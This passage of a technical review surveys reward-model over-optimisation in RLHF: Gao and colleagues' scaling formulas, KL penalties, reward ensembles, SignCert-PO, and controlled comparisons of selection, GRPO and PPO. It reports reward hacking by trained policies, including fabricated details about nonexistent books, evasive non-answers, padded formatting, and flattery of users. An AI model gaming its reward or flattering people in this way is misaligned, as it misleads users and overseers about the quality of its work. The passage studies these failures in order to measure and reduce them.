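Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They fitted one formula to best-of-n and another to PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

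The slope of the best-of-n curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which is zero at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, so its peak value is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. The slope of the PPO curve is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, which is zero when $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. At that point $\alpha - \beta \log d$ equals $\beta$, so the peak value is $\beta d$. The last two rows of the table use round coefficients chosen only for illustration.

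| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times that of the peak | 7.4 times that of the peak |
| Example coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.25 | α = 0.5, β = 0.2 |
| Example peak | 1.00 at 4 nats | 0.90 at 20 nats |

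In the example, best-of-n peaks at about 150 samples per prompt and would not lose its whole gain until about 24 million, so a developer would run out of compute first. PPO has no comparable limit, because it needs only more training steps to drift further.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of divergence. It then predicted gold scores well for $n$ up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The PPO formula also extrapolated well from small divergences to larger ones, but it can't be right near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

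Larger proxies gave better results under both methods. For PPO, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A lower β makes the peak later and higher. With α at 0.5, for example, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 performed little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved results, but making four passes over the same comparisons instead of one did not.

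The larger policy started with better answers and gained less. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence that more capable policies exploit a reward model no faster than less capable ones.

### Why the gold score falls

Optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't have to lower the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with a variance of 1 for the gold score and 0.5 for the noise. Each extra point of proxy score then comes with 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67 extra points of gold score on average, however high the proxy score goes.

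A decline occurs only if the proxy's scores are less accurate for the answers it scores highest. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where extra length stops helping.

Selection alone can produce such a decline. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once.

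Suppose an answer at percentile $u$ of the proxy's scores has a true quality of $u - u^{99}$. Quality rises with the proxy's score up to about the 95th percentile, then falls to zero at the very top. A single sample has an average quality of 0.49. The sample with the highest proxy score averages 0.82 out of 10 samples, 0.49 out of 100, and 0.09 out of 1,000. The policy hasn't changed, but drawing more samples makes it more likely that they include an overrated answer.

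Khalaf and colleagues also studied a softer version of best-of-n, which draws one of the $n$ answers at random with exponential weights. This lowers the risk of returning an overrated answer, but a developer needs some answers with known true rewards to find the best setting.

### Equal divergence is not equal optimisation

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, and it began to over-optimise at a higher divergence. Without a KL penalty, PPO's divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas best-of-n's grows only with the logarithm of $n$. PPO therefore looks inefficient but slow to over-optimise when gold score is plotted against divergence.

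This difference mostly disappears on a graph of gold score against proxy score. At first, PPO needed a somewhat higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score then peaked higher. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had likewise found the two methods about equally good at the same average reward, even though PPO had moved further from its starting model.

KL divergence counts every change to the policy, whether or not it affects the score. Suppose a reference model opens its answers with 16 equally common greetings, and training leaves the policy with only one of them. This adds log 16 = 2.77 nats of divergence without improving the answers. Best-of-43 has about the same divergence, but if scores follow a normal distribution, it raises the average score by 2.2 standard deviations. PPO makes many changes that add divergence without improving the answers, because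 its updates are noisy and all tokens share the same parameters.

Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. The proxy's score is a better basis, since both methods are designed to raise it. Even within one method, divergences from different studies may not be comparable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, estimated PPO's divergence as half the average squared log-ratio, which is accurate only when the policy has changed little. If every log-ratio were 4, the true divergence would be 4 nats and this estimate would be 8.

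### The KL penalty and early stopping

Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at the same divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping earlier. They warn that this result may depend heavily on PPO's other settings.

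A higher learned reward at the same divergence is therefore not enough to show that answers are better. He et al. used such a comparison to support their double KL penalty, although they also had an AI judge compare the answers.

A developer can set a KL budget for early stopping by saving the policy at several divergences, having people compare the answers, and keeping the version they like best. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a budget measured on a small policy would also have worked for a larger one trained against the same proxy, but not for one trained against a different proxy. A budget measured on best-of-n would have stopped PPO much too soon.

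A developer can also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting the same total distance among $k$ successive reward models adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. In the PPO example, four reward models would add 1.24 to the peak of 0.90. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

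### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer by accident, others may not. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

Suppose the five proxies score one answer 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score another answer 1.3. The first answer wins on the mean, 1.4 to 1.3, because of a single high score. The second wins on the lowest score, 1.3 to 1. It also wins on the variance rule with λ at 0.5, because the first answer's variance of 0.64 lowers its score to 1.08.

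The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In half the experiments, Coste and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples (a KL divergence of 8.4 nats) and PPO for 3,000 steps.

Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score under best-of-n by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules did not lead to over-optimisation, but averaging the proxies' scores did when the labels were noisy.

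Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced quality. With a single proxy and noisy labels, preventing over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. This complicates Gao and colleagues' result, because here the benefit of a small penalty depended on the reward it was combined with.

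The improvements look smaller when expressed as win rates, which don't depend on where the gold score's zero is set. The table shows how often, with noisy labels, the gold model scored answers from the variance rule higher than those from a single proxy.

| Proxy size | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61.3% | 59.0% |
| 44 million | 58.2% | 63.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 73.8% | 63.1% |

A proxy's test loss was a poor predictor of its robustness to over-optimisation. Among five 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss did not lead to over-optimisation, while some with lower losses did.

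Coste and colleagues also published sample answers, which show that the two methods failed differently. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-n with a single proxy named the right airport but added an irrelevant, garbled remark about flights from San Francisco. PPO with a single proxy produced a long paragraph that repeatedly called the airport "a major hub". The ensembles' answers were more sensible but still unreliable on facts, placing the same airport anywhere from 10.7 to 70 miles away.

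Proxies with the same pretraining and data can share such blind spots, and then no rule for combining their scores will help. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier work in which ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. Every possible answer has an independent gold score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, the gain in gold score is at most

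$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from $K$ is the usual one for an optimal policy with normally distributed scores. The limit from $M$ exists because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no information about any others. At best, a policy can pick the highest-scoring of the roughly $2pM$ relevant answers among them, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

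If $p$ is 1%, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 2.3 standard deviations and 300,000 allow up to 4.2, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the maximum gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with $\log(pM)$, which means ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. Nobody can measure $p$ for a real model, so the rule can be used to adjust a budget but not to choose the initial one. It also assumes that the policy uses its divergence efficiently, which policies trained with PPO do not.

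The model explains why gains level off but not why quality falls. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected gold score given the comparisons, so a policy that raises the proxy score also raises the expected gold score. Actual over-optimisation must therefore come from differences between trained reward models and this ideal proxy.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them into 300,000 comparisons. They trained ten proxies of each size on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of $n$, up to 8,192, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts. The table shows how much of the variation in these peaks ($R^2$) each formula explained.

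| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly support logarithmic growth over growth with $M$ or its square root. The support for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is less clear. The two fit about equally well for the smallest proxy, but $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The abstract gives $R^2$ values of 97% to 99%, but with noisy labels they were between 94.7% and 96.3%.

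The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the gain from larger datasets may therefore come from a greater variety of prompts. They also repeated the analysis with exponential weights in place of best-of-n and got similar fits. Exponential weighting imitates the KL-regularised optimum by reweighting 8,192 existing samples. No policy was trained with PPO, so the experiment can't show whether trained policies follow the same law.

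### Advantages with an uncertain sign

If the reward model gets the sign of an advantage wrong, a policy gradient reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) measures how easily the sign of each advantage could flip.

Most reward models compute a score as $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is a list of numbers that the network derives from the answer, and $w$ and $b$ belong to the small output layer. With the group average as the baseline, answer $j$ has the advantage $A_j = w \cdot (h_j - \bar h)$. Changing $w$ by a distance τ changes this advantage by at most $\tau \|h_j - \bar h\|$, so the smallest change that can flip its sign is

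$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two answers have advantages of 1.5 and 0.5, and their features lie at distances of 1 and 2 from the group average. Then Δ is 1.5/1 = 1.5 for the first answer and 0.5/2 = 0.25 for the second. With ε at 0.3, the advantages become 1.2 and −0.1. The method gives less weight to a high score if the answer is unusual for its group, and it reverses the update for the most doubtful answers, those with Δ below ε.

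Ono and colleagues added this rule to Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows how often a gold model ranked the trained policy's answers above reference answers.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after supervised fine-tuning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
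| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training failed badly. It made no difference to the Qwen model's summaries, where another method, regularising the reward model's training, reached 78.3%. The ensemble did much worse than in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Ono and colleagues built it from three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones did not improve the Pythia model's summaries, where the ensemble did worst.

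With the Pythia model, SignCert-PO also outperformed perfect early stopping of Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100 nats, but this peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final score. Early stopping can only choose among the policies that a run passes through, whereas changing the updates can lead to better ones. Both methods still needed the KL penalty, because they collapsed when its coefficient was as low as 0.001.

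These results are probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the settings for every method by the gold model's win rate, which a developer could do only by paying for many human comparisons. They also did not test the rule with PPO's critic.

Selection can't directly suppress a good answer, but it can still reinforce a bad one that the reward model overrates.

### Whether selection prevents exploitation

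Selecting among samples does not by itself prevent exploitation of the reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, both best-of-$n$ and PPO over-optimised the proxy, and PPO reached the higher gold score before declining. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using best-of-$n$, with $n$ up to 405. The answers chosen by the standard Bradley–Terry model had the highest proxy scores of the three but the lowest gold scores.

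Over-optimisation also occurs without PPO or a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisers directly on comparisons with DPO and two similar methods. Win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as divergence grew. With loose KL constraints, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these results well, as did a quadratic in $d$, the form of their best-of-n curve.

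Over-optimising a learned reward with best-of-n is difficult in practice because it takes so many samples. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU-hours to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and with clean labels they still found it difficult to observe over-optimisation. A developer who picks the best of 16 or 64 answers optimises against the reward much less strongly than a long PPO run does.

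Selection also can't give the policy new behaviours. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, optimised the same proxies with best-of-n, up to $n = 256$, and with RLOO, a policy-gradient method with a leave-one-out baseline. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters and used the average of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. By the end of RLOO training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. Any noisy proxy would produce some gap, but in the run they describe in detail, the unmatched share grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold score levelled off and hardly fell, which they attribute to the KL penalty.

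The habits the policies learned depended on the proxy. In one combination of policy and proxy, extra formatting contributed nothing to the unsupported gain early in training but accounted for 35% of it by the end. Best-of-n showed no such effect. Policies trained against a Qwen-based proxy invented details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95% before training. Those trained against a Llama-based proxy learned to avoid answering, leaving 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training.

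None of these gold-model experiments fine-tuned a policy on its own selected answers over several rounds. Doing so can also build habits, such as the random emoji in Dong and colleagues' early RAFT experiment. One round of selection with a modest $n$ limits exploitation because it involves little optimisation, and repeated rounds weaken that limit.

### What a simulated annotator leaves out

A gold model always gives the same answer the same score, whereas people disagree with one another and with their own earlier choices. Reversing 25% of the labels at random reproduces the amount of disagreement but not its causes. Random errors average out as the dataset grows, but the reward model learns the errors that labellers share, such as trusting a confident tone, more accurately.

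The simulation also defines quality as whatever the annotator chooses. Gao and colleagues call this its main limitation, because labellers may choose answers that only appear to do what they want. In an early experiment with human feedback, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. A policy can similarly exploit people's judgement by flattering them, which was the problem with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. A gold-model experiment would count such an answer as a failure only if the gold model happened to score it low.

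Because the gold model is itself a learned reward model, it probably shares some of the proxy's mistakes. On the riddle about holes and water, the gold model gave an answer about potholes 0.55, a higher score than it gave the correct answer, "A sponge". When both models overrate an answer, the experiment counts it as an improvement, so these studies may understate exploitation. Wang and colleagues checked their gold scores against AI judges from an unrelated model family. The judges agreed with the gold scores on about 86% of pairs, but all the models could still share some errors.

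Stiennon and colleagues observed the same rise and fall with human labellers, so it is not an artefact of the simulation. The positions of the peaks are much less likely to apply to people. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warn that their curves may not hold for more capable policies.

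## Controlled comparisons of policy gradients and selection

Selecting among answers sampled from the current policy differs from a policy gradient only in how the answers are weighted. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) therefore treats RAFT as a variant of REINFORCE with rewards of 1 or 0.

Five studies trained the same starting models on the same rewards with both kinds of method. Two used learned rewards and three used verifiers. None tracked how a learned reward diverges from true quality during training, so they are more informative about stability and quality than about reward exploitation.

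### PPO, REINFORCE and selection on learned rewards

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) asked whether a simpler policy gradient could replace PPO. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to chat, using Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with reference answers on 1,000 test prompts. The table gives the win rates.

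| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RAFT, 4 answers per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, 2 answers per prompt | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a critic, λ = 1, no clipping | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
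| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Selection beat PPO in every column, but RLOO, a simple policy gradient method, beat selection in every column with the same number of samples.

PPO's score on Llama chat looks more like the result of a failed run than a fair measure of the algorithm. Its answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO and RAFT with four samples. On summaries, where short answers are normal, PPO trailed RAFT by only about 5 points. Huang and colleagues' best PPO policy won nearly 80% of its comparisons on the same summarisation task, although GPT-3.5 judged those comparisons.

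Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards, which hurt RAFT much more than RLOO. Suppose two answers score 1 and 0, and the noise on each has a standard deviation of 3. The better answer then scores higher only 59% of the time, and in the other 41% RAFT trains on the worse answer at full weight. RLOO's advantages have the wrong sign just as often, but the noise averages to zero over many samples, leaving the average advantages unchanged. A reward model's consistent mistakes don't cancel, so this test doesn't show that RLOO resists exploiting them.

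A stronger KL penalty also hurt RAFT more than RLOO. With β between 0.25 and 1, RAFT got lower reward than RLOO and still moved further from the reference model. In RAFT, the penalty can only change which sampled answer is selected. RAFT then trains the policy to imitate that answer, even if every answer in the group has a poor penalised score. RLOO can lower the probability of an answer that has drifted too far from the reference model.

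### A benchmark with equal tuning

Ahmadian and colleagues compared a handful of methods. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google (2025) compared seventeen methods on the same two tasks, using 2-billion-parameter Gemma models and more than 3,500 training runs. They tested each algorithm with 27 settings, combining three values each of the learning rate, the KL weight and one parameter specific to the algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the best policies' answers with those of the supervised model.

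| Method | Summaries | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69% | 69% |
| DPO, with new comparisons during training | 69% | 69% |
| IPO, a variant of DPO | 69% | 51% |
| Best-of-n cloning | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE without baseline | 64% | 67% |
| RSO | 61% | 66% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues list best-of-n cloning, GRPO, REINFORCE, DPO and IPO as the top performers, but best-of-n cloning and IPO were top performers only on summaries. On chat, PPO scored one point higher than best-of-n cloning and eight points higher than IPO.

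These win rates are based on only 200 prompts, so chance alone could produce a difference of about 9 points between two of them. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is well outside that range, and best-of-n cloning's 10-point lead is just outside it. The one-point difference on chat could easily be due to chance.

The judge was also only 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of $p$ would appear as $0.3 + 0.4p$, so even a policy that always won would score about 70%. GRPO scored 75%, which could be luck or could mean that the judge's mistakes were not random. The judge and the reward model both come from the Gemma family, so they may overrate the same answers.

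The grid also had only three values per parameter. The best learning rate was usually the lowest one, so a lower rate might have worked better. PPO's third parameter was the sampling temperature, with values of 1, 1.5 and 2. The grid didn't cover λ, the clipping range or the number of passes over each batch, although λ mattered a lot in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests. Under the equal budget, PPO was therefore tuned less thoroughly than best-of-$n$ cloning, whose only method-specific parameter is $n$.

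Some policies collapsed, and one published summary repeats the fragment "increa" until the text breaks off. Spangher and colleagues warn that such collapse sometimes produced artificially high rewards, and reward was one of the criteria for choosing which runs to include in the final comparison.

### Comparisons with verifiers

The verifier studies trained models on mathematics or similar puzzles. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) drew problems from a collection of about 860,000 and, in each iteration, sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems. They tested plain RAFT and also RAFT++, which adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping but still trains only on the best answers.

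*Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (Carrino, Sassella and colleagues, 2026) used much smaller models and 1,800 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with eight answers per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned another 0.1.

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared selection with GRPO on puzzles about ranges of integers. A typical puzzle asks the model to keep the even numbers in a range, square them and report the median. For selection, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers to each of 100 puzzles from the base model in a single round, then fine-tuned on the correct ones. GRPO also used 19,200 answers in total, but they were sampled eight at a time from the current policy. Chaudhry trained three seeds per method and registered the main hypotheses before training.

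The table gives average accuracy on each study's main tests, with Chaudhry's mixed-difficulty puzzles in the last row.

| Study and model | Before training | Selection | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 23.6% | 52.3% (RAFT), 56.1% (RAFT++) | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Xiong and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 13.1% | 25.9% (RAFT), 27.6% (RAFT++) | 28.4% | 26.9% |
| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.8% | 8.7% | 25.6% | – |
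| Carrino and colleagues, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32.8% | 36.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Carrino and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B | 17.2% | 19.0% | 20.1% | – |
| Chaudhry, Qwen3 4B | 67.3% | 69.6% | 78.8% | – |

(For the untrained Llama 1B model, Carrino and colleagues print an average of 13.4%, but their five scores average 17.2%.)

GRPO scored highest in every row, beating the best selection method by 0.2 to 16.9 points. Only Xiong and colleagues included PPO, which did about as well as plain RAFT and worse than RAFT++ and GRPO. These studies therefore provide much more evidence about GRPO than about PPO.

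Unlike simple selection, GRPO samples continually from the current policy, trains on wrong answers, subtracts a baseline, and learns nothing from prompts whose answers all get the same reward. PPO adds a critic.

### Fresh samples

The size of GRPO's lead seems to depend strongly on how often selection draws new samples. RAFT++ sampled from the current policy in every iteration and came within a point of GRPO on both models. In Chaudhry's comparison, where samples were drawn only once, selection trailed GRPO by 8.4 to 10.9 points.

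Chaudhry tested the effect of fresh samples most directly, on 73 puzzles that the base model solved sometimes but not always. One round of selection reached 66.9%, and GRPO reached 77.8%. Three rounds of selection, with the second and third sampling from the latest policy, reached 70.1%. Resampling closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%.

That share is uncertain. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points, and re-evaluating the same model on another machine could change accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Three-round selection also trained on 18% more answers and took 18% more optimiser steps. But it refreshed its samples only three times, while GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, so fresh samples may account for more than 30%. A version of selection that resampled at every step would be a better test, but Chaudhry did not train one.

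Samples also become outdated within an iteration as the model is updated. To correct for this, Xiong and colleagues added PPO's probability ratio and clipping to RAFT. The resulting method, RAFT++, raised accuracy by 3.8 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Llama. But adding the ratio without clipping gave worse results than plain RAFT. When all weights are positive, the ratio gives a token more weight as its probability rises, which makes the probability rise faster. The benefit of RAFT++ therefore seems to depend on limiting each update as well as correcting for outdated samples.

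### Negative examples

Carrino and colleagues isolated the effect of negative examples by setting every negative advantage in GRPO to zero and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. This lowered the smallest model's average from 25.6% to 17.0%, below its score before training. The average fell by only 1.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.3 points for the Llama model. On the Chinese mathematics and science tests, some of these two models' scores rose and others fell.

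Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is "indispensable", but their results support this only for the smallest model. That model's answers shrank to almost nothing within 20 training steps, both under RAFT and under GRPO without negative advantages. The format reward may have contributed. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, RAFT still trains on the highest-scoring one, which may be rewarded only for its format, and a very short answer is easy to format correctly.

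In larger models, leaving out negative examples seems mainly to reduce variety. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, but its entropy (the unpredictability of its next token) fell quickly and its progress then slowed. GRPO kept more variety and overtook it. Xiong and colleagues raised RAFT++'s upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 on the Llama model, which kept the entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training. Negative examples therefore help preserve variety, but raising the clipping limit can preserve some of it without them.

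The closest test with a learned reward compares RLOO with RAFT on the same number of samples. RLOO's lead averaged 5.2 points with two answers per prompt and 2.4 with four, across three combinations of task and model. This lead combines the effects of negative examples, a baseline and the size of the score differences. Neither study with learned rewards isolated the effect of negative examples.

### Baselines

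Removing the baseline from a policy gradient can also remove the negative examples, which makes one of the ablations harder to interpret. Carrino and colleagues trained a simplified GRPO without the ratio or the clip, then replaced its group-based advantages with the raw rewards. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on the English mathematics tests fell from 38.3% to 30.9%, below the model's 32.8% before training. They conclude that advantages are crucial. But their raw rewards were never negative, so the change removed both the baseline and every update that pushed a sample's probability down, leaving what was in effect reward-weighted fine-tuning on fresh samples.

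Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, so plain REINFORCE trained on negative examples even without a baseline. Subtracting the average reward for each problem didn't improve the reward, and it increased the policy's drift.

The simplest comparison on a learned reward is in Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, which tested REINFORCE with and without a baseline. The baseline added 5 points on summaries and 2 on chat, but both gains could be due to chance. The type of baseline seemed to matter more in Ahmadian and colleagues' tests, where replacing REINFORCE's single moving average with RLOO's baseline for each prompt raised the win rates by 3.5, 9.7 and 6.9 points. However, RLOO with two answers per prompt also used twice as many samples. A baseline for each prompt should help more with a learned reward than with a verifier, because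 it removes the arbitrary level of the learned scores.

### The implicit choice of prompts

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are right or all are wrong, so in effect it filters out such problems. Xiong and colleagues consider this its main advantage over plain REINFORCE. Removing problems with only wrong answers from REINFORCE's batches raised the reward substantially, while removing those with only correct answers helped little. With both kinds removed, REINFORCE averaged 28.5% on Llama, compared with 24.2% without filtering and 28.4% for GRPO.

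Another of their results doesn't fit this explanation. Subtracting the average reward also cancels the updates from problems whose answers are all correct or all wrong, yet it didn't help REINFORCE. If one of four answers is correct, the centred rewards are 1.5 and −0.5, and GRPO's advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. If two are correct, both methods give 1 and −1. The two updates never differ by more than about 15%, so they should have led to similar policies. Differences between runs may explain why they didn't, and the published accuracies have no margins of error.

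Chaudhry also tested this idea by giving selection only the problems that GRPO would learn from. Of the 100 mixed puzzles, the base model had solved 73 between one and seven times in eight attempts. Chaudhry predicted that selection on these 73 would recover most of GRPO's lead, but it scored 2.7 points lower than selection on all 100. GRPO's score hardly changed, because uninformative groups already had no effect on its training. The share of groups whose answers all agreed grew from less than 30% early in training to between 61% and 70% at the end.

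Using a fixed list of problems also doesn't control how often each one counts in training. Hard puzzles made up 34 of the 100 puzzles, but only 7% of the correct answers that selection trained on. On hard test puzzles, selection scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, little or no better than the base model's 29.0%, whereas GRPO reached 58.0% after training on the mixed set. Limiting the number of answers per problem, as Singh and colleagues did, might have narrowed this gap.

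Prompt filtering matters much less for chat models. Learned scores rarely tie, so GRPO seldom skips a prompt, and best-of-n selection keeps one answer for every prompt, however difficult. If prompt filtering explains GRPO's lead on mathematics, that lead should shrink on a learned reward.

### The critic

None of these studies changed only the critic, but Ahmadian and colleagues came close. Their policy gradient with λ = 1, which kept the critic only as a baseline, beat PPO by 2.8 to 20.3 points. Replacing the critic with a moving average added only a further 0.3 to 3.0 points.

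Most of PPO's deficit therefore came from something other than having a critic. Clipping is an unlikely cause, since it affected less than 5% of each batch on average and removing it made little difference. The remaining candidate is λ, and in separate runs the reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. So PPO did worse the more its advantages relied on the critic's predictions for unfinished answers. This fits later work by Qi and colleagues, in which training the critic on actual results made PPO more stable.

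The other studies compare only whole algorithms. In Spangher and colleagues' benchmark, PPO and a simpler actor-critic method had nearly identical win rates (58% and 56% on summaries, 59% each on chat). GRPO, which uses the same ratio and clip as PPO but no critic, scored much higher. The critic is a plausible cause, but GRPO also sampled groups of at least ten answers per prompt, which could explain the gap too. Xiong and colleagues found PPO 3.8 points behind GRPO on one model and 1.5 behind on the other. Becker and colleagues' tests showed that such gaps can also depend on the clipping rule.

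### Why the results differ

The verifier studies gave selection very different conditions.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Carrino and colleagues | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | about 860,000 | 1,800 | 73 or 100 |
| Model size | 3B and 7B | 0.5B to 1.5B | 4B |
| When selection samples | every iteration | every batch | once, or in three rounds |
| GRPO's lead over selection | 0.2 to 4.0 points | 1.1 to 16.9 points | 7.7 to 10.9 points |

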